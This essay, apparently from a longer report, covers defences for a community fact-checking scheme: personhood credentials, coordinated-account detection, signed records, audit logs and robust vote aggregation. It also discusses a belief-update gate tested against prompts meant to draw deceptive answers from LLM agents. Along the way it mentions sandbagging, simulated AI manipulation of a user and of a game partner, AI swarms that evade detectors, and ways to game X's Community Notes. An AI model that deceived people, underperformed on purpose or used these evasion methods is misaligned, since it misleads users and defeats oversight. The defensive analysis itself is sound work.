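There are four documents but only one claim about the water, and nobody after the blogger has checked it. If the blogger now links to the institute's report, this becomes circular citation, in which sources support each other and none has outside evidence. A reader who clicks from one to the next will always find another citation. Deleting the blog would make the problem worse, because the three copies would remain and nobody could see where they came from.

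The miscount greatly changes what a reader should believe. Suppose the reader initially gives a 10% chance that the water is over the limit, and a source that investigates for itself gets the answer right 70% of the time. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so four would raise the probability from 10% to 77%, while one raises it only to 21%. The formula for effective voices also gives a count of one, since four sources that always make the same mistakes have ρ = 1 and 4/(1+3) = 1. If the blogger would have published the figure whatever the truth, even that one report provides no evidence and the probability stays at 10%.

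The origins of real sources have been obscured in similar ways. In Maristany de las Casas's audit, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes, listing it alongside verified sources. A reader could easily have mistaken the repost for independent confirmation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles, Community Notes and chatbots' answers. A chatbot that consulted Wikipedia might then attribute a Pravda story to Wikipedia.

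Sources that repeat a claim can still add evidence. If the local reporter had phoned the laboratory and confirmed the reading, the news site would count as a second source, even though the story began with the blog. The volunteer should therefore find out what each author checked that the others did not.

An adversary can also misuse the idea of independence to dismiss real agreement. In an article about food restrictions in Gaza, the Hanover Institute discounted six documents from five organisations as "a count of assertions". It argued that each organisation had gathered material, applied its own threshold and published, so another document would not change the kind of evidence available. That would be a good objection if the organisations had copied one another. But five laboratories testing the same town's water also follow similar procedures, and if each takes its own samples, their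 agreement is much stronger evidence than one result.

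## Verifying participants and auditing claims

Results from five laboratories are stronger evidence than a result from one only if all five exist and each took its own samples. A group that relies on agreement therefore has to check who its participants are, whether they act independently, where their documents came from and how they reached their conclusions. Passing one of these checks is weak evidence of passing the others. For example, a volunteer with a verified identity can submit a forged certificate or use a genuine one to support a false note.

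### What a personhood credential proves

A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for such a system. Each issuer, such as a government, must give a person at most one credential, and the holder must be able to use it without revealing who they are or letting anyone connect their accounts on different services.

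1. A resident shows an issuer, perhaps with a passport, that they are a person who has not already received a credential from it.
2. The resident's phone sends the note scheme a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the resident holds a valid credential and has not yet used it to join this scheme.
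3. The scheme opens an account under a pseudonym that works only there. If the resident later breaks the rules, the scheme can refuse any new account based on the same credential.

The scheme never learns the resident's name, and the issuer never learns that the resident joined. Even if the scheme, the issuer and a dating site pooled their records, they could not use the credential to discover that they had a user in common. They might still find out through ordinary tracking, such as by recognising the resident's browser.

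Adler and colleagues based the idea on the assumptions that AI cannot pass as a person offline and cannot break advanced cryptography. The second assumption holds only until someone finds a weakness in the algorithms an issuer uses, so issuers need a way to replace them.

Community Notes already requires each contributor to have a unique phone number, to make fake accounts harder to create. Adler and colleagues consider phone numbers too easy to collect to prove that two accounts belong to different people. In the earlier calculation, adding 20 coordinated false votes to those of 101 honest raters made the majority no more accurate than a coin toss. One person with 20 phone numbers could cast all 20 false votes. If the scheme instead required credentials from a single issuer, and the issuer's limit of one per person held, an attacker would need credentials from 20 people.

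A credential could also show that a person operates an AI writer. If the scheme barred that AI writer, the credential would keep the operator from registering another one the next day. But it would not reveal the operator's identity, so someone harmed by a false note would still not know whom to hold responsible.

### Extra, rented and stolen credentials

Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online. But one person can then get a credential from each issuer, and the privacy protections prevent the scheme from detecting this. If the scheme accepted three issuers, seven people could supply the 20 false votes. Among 11 honest raters, two false votes do serious damage, and one person with two credentials could cast both. A small scheme should therefore accept few issuers, although refusing an issuer may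 shut out people who have no other credential.

People can also rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets people use a credential without limit. Workers would verify accounts and hand them over to AI, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles websites use to block bots. If a service allows only one account per credential, each person can rent out only one account there. But that account would still pass the check, because a real person opened it. Issuers can make renting harder by having credentials expire quickly or by asking holders to prove again that they are present, but these measures also make honest use more tedious.

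Theft creates a similar conflict. A thief gains little from a stolen credential if the victim can easily cancel and replace it, but if replacement is too easy, people can collect several credentials by pretending to have lost one. An issuer can also cheat by creating credentials for people who don't exist, and a dishonest service can use the credential check as an excuse to ask for photographs of passports.

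### World ID in 2026

The best-known system of this kind is World ID, which enrols people by scanning their eyes with a device called the Orb. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company that led its development. Adler and two co-authors also worked at OpenAI, though they write in their paper that it does not endorse any particular system.

World ID had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that the company counted about 17.9 million by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. Tinder was extending a Japanese trial to the United States to let users show that a real person was behind a profile. Fortune (2026) adds that Zoom and Docusign have announced support for parts of the system, and that Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, thinks some proof of being human may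 become inevitable.

An April upgrade to World ID addressed lost and lent credentials. *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business* (Salmon, 2026) describes account recovery, replaceable keys and single-use codes meant to protect anonymity. The new design is also meant to check that the same person is present each time, not just that the credential is valid, according to *World ID Expands With Tinder, Zoom Features* (Mahasenan, 2026). That should make renting accounts harder, but the design goal doesn't show how many rented accounts the system catches. Someone can also prove they are present and then paste in whatever an attacker has sent them.

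The company's announcement on Business Wire describes a tool that makes an AI agent wait for a person's approval and records that approval. The operator of an AI writer could use it to approve each draft note. The record would show that a person approved the note, but not that they had read the laboratory certificate.

World ID's sign-ups amount to about 0.2% of the world's population, so a scheme that required it would exclude almost everyone. Credentials based on government documents would reach more people, but Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official ID and 3.3 billion have no official digital ID they can use online. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to dissidents. Even where credentials are freely available, people may not believe that they are anonymous, and readers may dismiss anyone without one. An employee of the water company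 who wants to reveal a real problem could therefore be afraid to get a credential and be ignored for not having one.

Adler and colleagues think credentials would exclude fewer people if services required them only for additional features. The note scheme could require credentials only from raters whose votes decide whether a note appears, and still let anyone write one. Raters would enrol once, so the check would add almost no delay to any note.

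### Detecting coordinated accounts

Twenty people with valid credentials can still vote on one organiser's orders. Platforms usually look for such groups the way they look for botnets, by comparing what the accounts do. Suppose two accounts each rate 50 of the scheme's 1,000 notes in a month. If both chose notes at random, they would have about 2.5 in common (50 × 50/1,000). An overlap of 40 would be practically impossible by chance, so a detector would flag the pair, especially if they gave the same ratings within minutes of each other.

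But volunteers don't choose notes at random. If both accounts belong to residents who rate only notes about their own town, and there are 60 such notes, they would share about 42 on average, so an overlap of 40 would be ordinary. The detector's designer has to define normal behaviour before the detector can identify anything as suspicious.

AI swarms are harder to detect because their varied personas avoid the synchrony that older detectors look for, as Schroeder and colleagues point out. Programs that recognise AI-written text cannot detect fake ratings, which contain no text. Adler and colleagues describe the same problem on social networks, where fake accounts can push an agenda by choosing which real people's posts to share.

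A detector can also make the opposite mistake and flag a real campaign. If a residents' association emails its members a link to the water note, dozens of them may give it the same rating that evening. Each may be sincere, but their ratings are hardly independent if they all rely on the association's email. Schroeder and colleagues note that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts, and they expect attackers to train swarms to imitate it. As the imitation improves, a detector has to flag more real campaigns to catch the fake ones.

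When most accounts are genuine, even an accurate detector will wrongly flag many of them. Suppose 500 of 100,000 accounts are coordinated, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Banning every flagged account would remove 450 coordinated accounts and 995 genuine ones, so 69% of the bans would be wrong.

Schroeder and colleagues want detection to raise attackers' costs, though they don't expect it to be foolproof, and they recommend continuous monitoring with public audits. Monitoring behaviour instead of content means the platform does not have to decide what is true. They doubt that platforms will adopt these measures voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money, but they also warn that a government could enforce mandatory rules selectively against platforms it dislikes. They also suggest an optional "AI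 shield" that labels posts likely to come from a swarm and lets users hide them. If the shield learns from users' feedback, a swarm could vote to clear its own posts and flag its opponents'.

For the water note, the scheme could count the ratings twice, with and without the flagged accounts, and display the note immediately if the result is the same. If the results differ, a person would have to review the flagged ratings, which could take hours or days. An attacker who only wants to delay the correct note could therefore have obviously fake accounts support it. Detection also reduces raters' privacy, since the scheme has to record which notes they rate, when, and perhaps from which device. Volunteers who organise openly, or who all care about one local subject, face the greatest risk of exclusion.

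### Signed records and watermarks

A laboratory can protect its certificate with a digital signature. Its computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a key that only the laboratory holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and changing a single digit in the file makes the check fail. Cameras can sign photographs much the same way. Adler and colleagues mention Truepic, a smartphone app that follows the C2PA industry standard for signed media and can attest that nobody has altered a picture.

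A signature establishes who vouched for a file and that the file has not changed since. It would expose a forged certificate, provided that the raters know the laboratory's real public key. A genuine certificate from another town would still pass, because its signature is valid. Nor does a signature show that the instrument worked or that staff reported every sample. A camera can sign an authentic photograph of a forged document or a recording of someone telling a lie, so raters still have to check the contents of a signed file.

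A watermark is a signal that a developer embeds in a model's output so that a program can later recognise the output as AI-generated. Adler and colleagues note that people can alter the output to hide the signal, that detection is imperfect even when nobody tries to hide it, and that users of some openly available models can delete the code that adds the watermark. Content without a watermark may therefore still be AI-generated. A watermark also doesn't show whether the content is true, since the AI writer's accurate note about the water would have one and a false note typed by a person would not.

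Records of origin can still show investigators where to look. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested this in a simulated mining settlement. Saboteurs cut the supports of mine faces at night, the faces collapsed days later, and a tribunal had to decide why. By default, the tribunal did not look closely at a face that people already believed was failing. An added rule required each warning to include the reading it had replaced, so the tribunal could see when an alarm had jumped overnight and examine that face closely.

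| Tribunal's verdict in 107 cases of real sabotage | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly found sabotage | 35 | 75 |
| Left the collapse unexplained | 28 | 28 |
| Blamed an innocent party | 44 | 4 |

The rule turned 40 false accusations into correct findings. It left the same number of cases unexplained, so it did not make the tribunal more cautious. False accusations occurred in six of the ten new runs, and the rule removed all of them in five of those six. This evidence comes from one artificial world with simple rule-following inhabitants, and no attacker tried to forge the earlier readings.

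The note scheme could use the same idea by keeping earlier versions of a source. If the lead reading on a web page rose tenfold overnight with no new test date, a volunteer would know to phone the laboratory. Checking a signature takes seconds, while phoning may take a day. The privacy risk falls mainly on people who supply evidence, because the time, place and device attached to a signed photograph could identify a whistleblower. Small laboratories and residents with old phones may be unable to sign anything, so the scheme should treat unsigned documents as unverified, not suspect.

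### Auditing a chain of reasoning

Even if every document is signed, someone in a chain of claims can draw a conclusion that the documents don't support. Moldoveanu and Baum propose auditing these chains and redressing breaches of trust, especially by people who make a chain impossible to check. In the water example, an auditor would ask each speaker what entitled them to their claim, find the link where "twelve samples were under the limit" became "the city's water is safe", and ask whoever made the change to justify the new claim or withdraw it.

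That audit is much easier if participants record their reasons as they go. *Symposium* (2026) describes a format for communities of AI agents that do scientific work. An agent that publishes an argument must link each assertion to evidence or to an earlier assertion that supports it, and it is responsible for describing the evidence correctly. Separating evidence from assertions makes shared sources easier to see. If the note about excessive lead listed its four sources this way, with the links between them, a reader could trace all four to the same blog. Agents may also cite the main conclusion of an earlier argument, so a reader may have to trace several arguments to reach a measurement.

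An auditor also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the record. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for teams of AI agents and robots in which participants sign every message and list the earlier messages they are acting on. Listing a message counts as an admission that the sender acted because of it. A shared log seals the messages in batches using hashes, so that anyone can detect a later change or deletion. Du and Chen note that without such records, the best methods on an existing test identified the responsible agent only 53.5% of the time and the exact faulty step 14.2% of the time.

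Audita gives each participant a degree of responsibility instead of naming one culprit. The usual formula is 1/(k+1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change for the participant's action to decide the outcome. Suppose a note needs ten approvals and a false note gets exactly ten. Any one of those raters could have stopped it by refusing, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. With 11 approvals, one other rater would also have had to refuse, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. With 20 approvals, each has a responsibility of 1/11. These numbers measure how much each action mattered, not shares of blame, so they need not add up to one.

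An insider could use this measure to frame someone. A dishonest program might write a false note only after a certain volunteer posts, and cite that post as its reason. The false note would not have existed without the volunteer, even though the volunteer did nothing wrong. Du and Chen therefore count participants as culpable only if they also broke a duty that the system had registered in advance. The note scheme would need to record duties such as "check which town the certificate covers" before anything goes wrong.

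In Du and Chen's tests on groups of models solving mathematics problems, Audita's errors in assigning responsibility were about a third of the usual method's. Its guarantees assume that nobody steals a signing key, that participants influence each other only through the log, and that auditors can rerun the system exactly. A note scheme would meet few of these conditions, because raters can agree on their votes in a private chat that the log doesn't record, and auditors can't rerun a newspaper's decision to print a story.

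After an audit finds the faulty link, someone still has to repair the damage. In Fenoglio's account, models generate candidate moves in a conversation and people decide what standing those moves have. If so, a program cannot fully repair the damage by retracting its own claim. For a false water note, the operator should withdraw it publicly, and the scheme should inform the people who saw it and reopen any later note that relied on it.

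A permanent log would also preserve embarrassing mistakes and the names of confidential sources. The scheme could reduce this risk by publishing only hashes of the documents and letting an auditor see the originals when someone challenges a note. Volunteers who know a subject well but dislike paperwork may leave. Listing sources takes minutes, but a full audit could take days, so the scheme should reserve full audits for notes that someone has challenged or that many people will see.

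### Belief records

Argument records show what a participant published, but an AI writer that works for months also stores conclusions and reuses them later. One planted conclusion could therefore affect many notes. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes making stored conclusions visible, with a five-part record for each. The paper calls these conclusions "beliefs" only in the sense of commitments that a system keeps and acts on, and does not claim that models believe things as people do.

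| Part of the record | Example for the claim "the town's water exceeds the lead limit" |
|---|---|
| Strength | 0.1, so the AI writer treats the claim as unlikely |
| Uncertainty | 0.5, because it has seen only one set of tests |
| Evidence | A link to the laboratory's certificate |
| Source reliability | High for the laboratory, low for an anonymous blog |
| Vulnerability | How easily alarming or repeated messages could change the record |

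When new information arrives, a language model proposes a change to the record. Other checks then trace the sources to their origins, so that four copies of one blog post count as one source. Finally, the system accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it. Li and colleagues call this gate a "cognitive firewall". Its main warning sign is a mismatch between pressure and evidence, which they calculate as

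m = (1 − q) × max(r, c).

Here q is the quality of the evidence, r measures pressure such as urgency or emotional language, and c is the risk that the sources are coordinating. A frightening message scores high if it comes without evidence, but low if it has a sound certificate attached, because q is then high.

The gate also limits how far one message can change the strength of a belief. The limit is

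B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r),

where Q combines the evidence's support, reliability, independence and consistency, u is the current uncertainty and η sets the scale. Take η = 1 and u = 0.5. A signed certificate with Q = 0.9 and r = 0.1 could change the strength by up to about 0.41. Four alarming copies of one blog post, with Q = 0.2 and r = 0.6, could change it by at most 0.04, or not at all if the system sets a higher minimum for Q. Ten such messages could still add up to 0.4, so another check compares the total change with all the evidence received so far.

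The factor (1 − u) in this formula looks backwards. Good evidence should change an uncertain belief more than a firmly supported one, but this factor makes it change the uncertain belief less. An AI writer with no information about a new subject (u = 1) could learn nothing from a genuine certificate unless it first lowered u some other way. This would be a serious weakness in a data void, where uncertainty is high and the first reliable document matters most.

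For groups, Li and colleagues add a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the influence of other agents' opinions. This number falls when those opinions share sources, lack evidence, seem coordinated or all come from one camp. The last factor resembles bridging, which ranks content by whether people who usually disagree approve of it. With the number near zero, hundreds of fake residents would hardly affect the AI writer. Li and colleagues describe what should raise or lower the number but give no formula, so a designer must decide how much each factor counts.

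### How the prototype performed

Li and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on 1,013 requests designed to draw deceptive answers from a model that handles both text and images. Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether the answers that got through were unsafe.

| Defence | Requests where an unsafe answer got through | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.92% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 38.01% | 11.00% |
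| A language model deciding alone | 3.65% | 25.00% |
| Belief records and gate | 8.19% | 1.00% |

The gate removed most of the unsafe answers and blocked far fewer harmless cases than the language model did alone. However, the 1.00% is a single case out of 100. When Li and colleagues repeated the check with 1,013 harmless cases, the gate blocked 25, or 2.47%, which is still about a tenth of the language model's rate.

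They also tested the gate with different limits on how many harmless cases it could block. Unsafe answers got through in 6.71% of the 1,013 requests with a limit of 5%, and in 1.78% with a limit of 25%. With a limit of 1%, the gate blocked nothing. These percentages also depend on the judge. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the first in 82% of cases, but in only 55% of those involving sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

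This test used one source at a time, so it didn't measure whether the gate can discount coordinated agreement. A smaller test came closer to measuring this. Over four rounds, attackers gave an agent built on GPT-4o mini several sources with one hidden origin, repeated the same message, or gradually changed what a trusted source claimed. Without a defence, the agent stored an unsafe conclusion in 74 of 240 cases. A list of verified sources reduced that to 24. The full gate reduced it to zero without blocking any of the 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. When Li and colleagues switched off the checks for shared origins and accumulated change, the number rose back to 74. The gate's protection in this test therefore came from those two checks, but the attacks were of the kinds that the checks are meant to detect. The tests didn't include forged records of origin or an attacker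 who adapts to the gate.

Another test used 400 attacks designed to make an agent choose a harmful tool. The gate stopped all of them, but so did a plain list of trusted tools. A designer with only a few well-known sources may not need anything more complicated.

Li and colleagues' other results came only from two simulations. In one, an assistant kept describing a risky investment as a sign of vision until the user stopped seeing the risk. In the other, a player in the game Werewolf betrayed a secret partner to win everyone else's trust. The gate reduced both kinds of manipulation, but Li and colleagues had assumed how beliefs respond to messages and how the gate changes that response. The proposals for whole populations, such as spotting polarisation early, also remain untested on groups of interacting language models.

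In the note scheme, belief records would suit the AI writer better than the volunteers. A file showing how easily each volunteer gives in to pressure would seriously invade their privacy and, if it leaked, give attackers a list of targets. Li and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest attaching the pressure score to each message, keeping it only briefly and letting people contest it. They also warn that automatic filters can misjudge some dialects, so a sincere resident who writes angrily might be given less weight than someone who lies calmly. While the gate holds a change for verification, that change can't affect any notes, so an attacker could publish conflicting documents just to delay a correct update.

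### Claims that someone could prove wrong

Marchal and colleagues name competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour as three properties that make an epistemic AI agent trustworthy. In the philosophy of science, a claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Li and colleagues' records show what a system relied on, whereas falsifiability is about whether anyone could find out that the system was wrong.

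A claim can have a complete record of evidence and still be too vague to test. For example, no test could refute "The town's water may not be right for everyone," however well its evidence is documented. A testable claim may also lack a record. "The kitchen tap at the town library has more lead than the law allows" might come from an anonymous post with no evidence attached, yet anyone with a testing kit could check it. The scheme needs both a record and a testable claim so that auditors don't have to start from nothing and can reach a conclusion.

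*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) applies a similar standard to records of an agent's deliberation, arguing that a record can be useful without being truthful, as long as it contains something a third party could check and find false. An AI writer's log that reads "consulted reliable sources" gives a third party nothing specific to check. If the log instead gives the certificate's number, the date of the tests and the number of samples, a volunteer can compare each detail with the original and find any that the program invented. The log should also state what would reverse the conclusion, such as a later test above the limit.

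The strength score in a belief record is harder to check, because it takes a large set of notes to show that a score such as 0.9 is wrong. If an AI writer gives 200 unrelated claims a strength of 0.9, and the scores are meant as probabilities, about 180 of the claims should turn out to be true. If only 160 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the scheme should no longer treat the AI writer's scores as accurate.

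Requiring falsifiable claims also has drawbacks. Identifying the tap that failed a test may reveal whose home it is in. A strict rule would also exclude a resident who reports that the water tastes strange, which is useful information even without a measurement. Laboratory tests can take days, and by then most of the original post's readers have already seen it. The scheme can avoid most of that delay by publishing a note if its claim can be tested, and ordering the test when somebody challenges the note.

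## Combining judgments so that a coordinated minority cannot decide

Identity checks and audits will miss some attackers, so a group also needs to combine its members' judgments in a way that limits those attackers' influence. It can take the median of numerical estimates, such as the amount of lead in water, instead of the average. X evaluates notes on divisive posts using bridging, a method that favors notes that people on both sides approve of. Both methods protect the group only up to a certain number of dishonest members.

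### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Suppose 100 people estimate the lead in a town's water as a percentage of the legal limit. Ninety are honest, and their estimates centre on 50, with about two-thirds between 40 and 60. The other ten are attackers who all say 100.

The mean is (90 × 50 + 10 × 100)/100 = 55. The median, which is the middle value when the estimates are in order, is about 51.4. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. Dropping 10% from each end removes the ten attackers' estimates and the ten lowest honest ones, which gives a trimmed mean of about 52.1.

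If the attackers exaggerate more and all say 1,000, the mean rises to 145, but the median and the trimmed mean don't change. As long as attackers make up less than half of the group, they can't push the median outside the range of the honest estimates. The trimmed mean is guaranteed to stay in that range only if it drops at least as many estimates from each end as there are attackers.

This protection makes the result somewhat less precise when everyone is honest. If errors are normally distributed, a median of 157 estimates is about as precise as a mean of 100, while a 10% trimmed mean needs about 106. Neither method corrects an error that most members share, such as reading micrograms as milligrams.

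### When fake identities are cheap

The next table keeps the 90 honest members and changes the number of attackers, who all say 100.

| Attackers | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 55 | 52 | 51 |
| 30 | 63 | 61 | 54 |
| 80 | 74 | 75 | 66 |
| 100 | 76 | 78 | 100 |

The trimmed mean starts to fail with the eleventh attacker, because it drops only ten estimates from the top. The median tolerates many more attackers, but fails completely once they outnumber honest members. No rule that treats all accounts alike can avoid this, because if 91 accounts report 100 and 90 report about 50, nothing in the estimates identifies the honest group.

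*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an account with a verified phone number costs about $3 a month to maintain. At that price, the 91 accounts needed to control the median would cost about $273 a month. Robust averaging therefore works only if something else limits the number of fake members, such as requiring a personhood credential or an invitation from someone the group already knows.

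### Agreement without a trusted counter

These calculations assume that someone trustworthy collects the estimates. A panel of AI agents that only exchange messages may have nobody in that role, and a dishonest agent can then tell different members different things.

Suppose agent A decides whether to publish the water note and tells B and C. B hears "publish" from A, but C tells B that A said "reject". Either A or C is lying, and B can't tell which. If B always follows A, a dishonest A can split the group by telling B and C different things. If B follows C's report instead, a dishonest C can make B go against an honest A's decision.

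A fourth agent solves the problem. B, C and D each receive A's order, pass it on to the other two and follow the majority of the three versions they have. If A is honest, one liar among the others is outvoted. If A is the liar, B, C and D are all honest and end up with the same three versions, so they make the same decision.

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved the general result in 1980. If participants cannot sign their messages, the honest ones are guaranteed to agree only when the group has more than three times as many participants as traitors. This is called the Byzantine agreement bound, after a story about Byzantine generals who must coordinate an attack even though some are traitors. A panel of ten agents can tolerate three traitors, but a panel of nine can tolerate only two.

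Unforgeable signatures remove this limit if messages also arrive within a known time. C can no longer misreport A's order, and if A signs two different orders, the others can compare them and reject both. The limit concerns only whether agents can reach agreement, and seven honest agents that all misread the certificate will still agree on the wrong answer.

Community Notes avoids the problem by having X's computers count all the ratings. X publishes the code and, after 48 hours, the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

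Engineers have proved a counterpart to the bound for networks whose members repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. It applies when no member listens to more than F attackers. In each round, every honest member ignores the F neighbours whose opinions are furthest above their own and the F furthest below, then averages the rest. This stops a stubborn attacker from gradually pulling everyone's opinion to an extreme.

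The members will still reach agreement if the network is well enough connected. For any two separate groups of members, someone in at least one group must listen to at least 2F + 1 people outside that group, so that at least one outside opinion remains after that person ignores up to 2F. With one attacker (F = 1), that means listening to at least three outsiders. If nobody in either of two neighbourhoods listens to more than two people from the other, everyone may ignore the other side completely, and the neighbourhoods may never agree.

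### How bridging works on X

A median of ratings would let the larger political camp decide every note. Bridging looks for approval that raters' viewpoints can't explain. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the core of X's program predicts each one as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is a baseline, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
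- i_u is the rater's own term, which is high for people who approve of most notes.
- i_n is the note's own term, which X uses as its helpfulness score.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The program chooses all these numbers together so that the predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. People who tend to rate the same notes the same way end up with similar viewpoint numbers. In practice, the scale runs roughly from left to right, even though the program receives no information about anyone's politics.

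According to Laprevotte's November 2026 paper, a note appears if its own term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks. X recalculates the scores every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks after someone writes it. Since late 2025, a second scoring model has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

### An example with two camps

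Suppose raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1, raters on the right have a viewpoint of +1, and the baseline plus the rater's term is 0.3 for everyone. Without the penalty, the note's own term is the mean of the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.3. Its viewpoint is half the difference between those two averages.

| Note under the water post | Left's average rating | Right's average rating | Note's own term | Note's viewpoint | Appears? |
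|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Public tests show lead well under the limit" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |
| The same, with a remark about the water company's past mistakes | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 | Yes |
| "The mayor's enemies are lying about the water again" | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |

The number of raters in each camp makes no difference here, so an attacker gains nothing by adding accounts to only one camp. If 90 people on the right approve of the third note and 10 on the left reject it, the note still scores 0.2 despite 90% approval.

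The penalty does make the total number of ratings matter. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that give the note no support. A note whose own term would be r without the penalty scores r × k/(k + 9) after k ratings, so the first note in the table needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40 and the second needs 36. The penalty stops a few friends from publishing a note immediately, but it also delays good notes.

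The program penalizes the rater and note terms five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms, so it tends to attribute approval to a shared viewpoint when it can. As a side effect, a "helpful" rating from someone who shares the note's viewpoint can lower the note's score, and Selvam and colleagues show that a "not helpful" rating sometimes raises it.

A single scale also misses disagreements unrelated to left and right. If twenty employees of the water company rate a note about their employer, some will be on the left and some on the right, so the program may treat their approval as broad agreement although they share an obvious interest. Adding more scales could help, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the program might then bridge differences in writing style or humour instead of opinion.

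### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The evidence that displayed notes are accurate is good but narrow. According to Miller and colleagues, medical professionals found 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate (Laprevotte gives 98% for the same study). Many authoritative sources cover vaccines, so the figure may not apply to notes about a local dispute or an hour-old news story.

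A bigger problem is that notes arrive late, historically after about 80% of a post's engagement. One study found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. If reposts follow the same pattern as engagement, that reduction applies only to the last fifth of them, so it removes only about 9% of the total. This may be why a study of the scheme's gradual introduction found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation.

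*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu et al., 2025) cites a study in which X never displayed the accurate notes written for 74% of the misleading posts that had them. Between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670 notes, about one in ten of those proposed.

Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had passed every other core check and were waiting for more ratings. A third would have passed if further ratings had resembled those they already had. But among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

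Laprevotte therefore proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X has already published. The comparison covers eight measures, including support and opposition in each camp. The note must also still pass after one extra hostile rating. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to those X published. When both systems published a note, the proposed rule typically did so 0.9 hours sooner.

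Laprevotte compared quality using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. About 86% of their ratings of the added notes were favourable, compared with 91% for all the notes X published. Using the rule alongside X's own also reduced the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress, from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the share that five accounts could get published, from 4.0% to 17.7%. A group that worries more about false notes than about missing ones might reasonably reject the rule.

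### Biased and coordinated raters

Truong and colleagues ran X's published program on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were really helpful. Each main simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Even with only honest raters, the program typically left at least 30–40% of the helpful notes unpublished. That share passed 80% when raters differed a lot in how generously they rated. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful.

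They then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. The program has a filter that removes people whose ratings often disagree with the final decisions, and it worked well while these raters were rare. When they made up about 12% of all raters and always rated this way, their ratings changed the final decisions, so the filter no longer removed them and the program published no helpful notes.

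A group that attacked only notes from one political side needed to be somewhat larger. At about 20% of raters, it suppressed every helpful note on that side without affecting the other side's. When honest raters were polarized or preferred rating certain kinds of notes, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the notes they targeted. The attack left evidence in the publication rate for the targeted side, which fell from about 20% to 1%.

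X had about 1.15 million raters in the data that Truong and colleagues used, so 12% would be nearly 140,000 people. But the simulations spread the bad raters at random over thousands of notes. Real people can choose what to rate, so a much smaller group can outnumber the honest raters on one note.

Columbia Journalism Review reports that an account called Shadow of Ezra asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate a note on one of its posts as unhelpful. The note had appeared about three hours after someone proposed it, and it lost its status about 24 hours after the appeal. Ordinary raters might also have changed the outcome, so the timing doesn't prove the appeal worked. Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

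Attackers can also promote a bad note by making it look as if both camps approve of it. Selvam and colleagues tested this on past data using only the core of X's program. Up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores could have passed the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings, for about $30 per note. The full program is harder to fool because it has other protections. Several of the researchers work on the program for X.

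- X looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, and can drop their ratings or recalculate the score without them.
- It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.
- A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale.
- X asks randomly chosen contributors to rate notes. If the score from their ratings differs too much from the overall score, the note does not appear.

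The random sample is the most promising of these, because attackers can no longer choose which of their accounts count. If X sampled 1% of raters, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts. However, this check can only stop a note from appearing, so it doesn't help a correct note that hostile raters have already suppressed.

Another approach is to give reliable raters more influence. Community Notes currently counts raters about equally after adjusting for their generosity and viewpoint. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) adds a weight for each rater, which rises if their ratings track the quality scores derived from everyone's ratings. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, this version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy on widely rated notes. It also limited the damage from simulated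 attacks.

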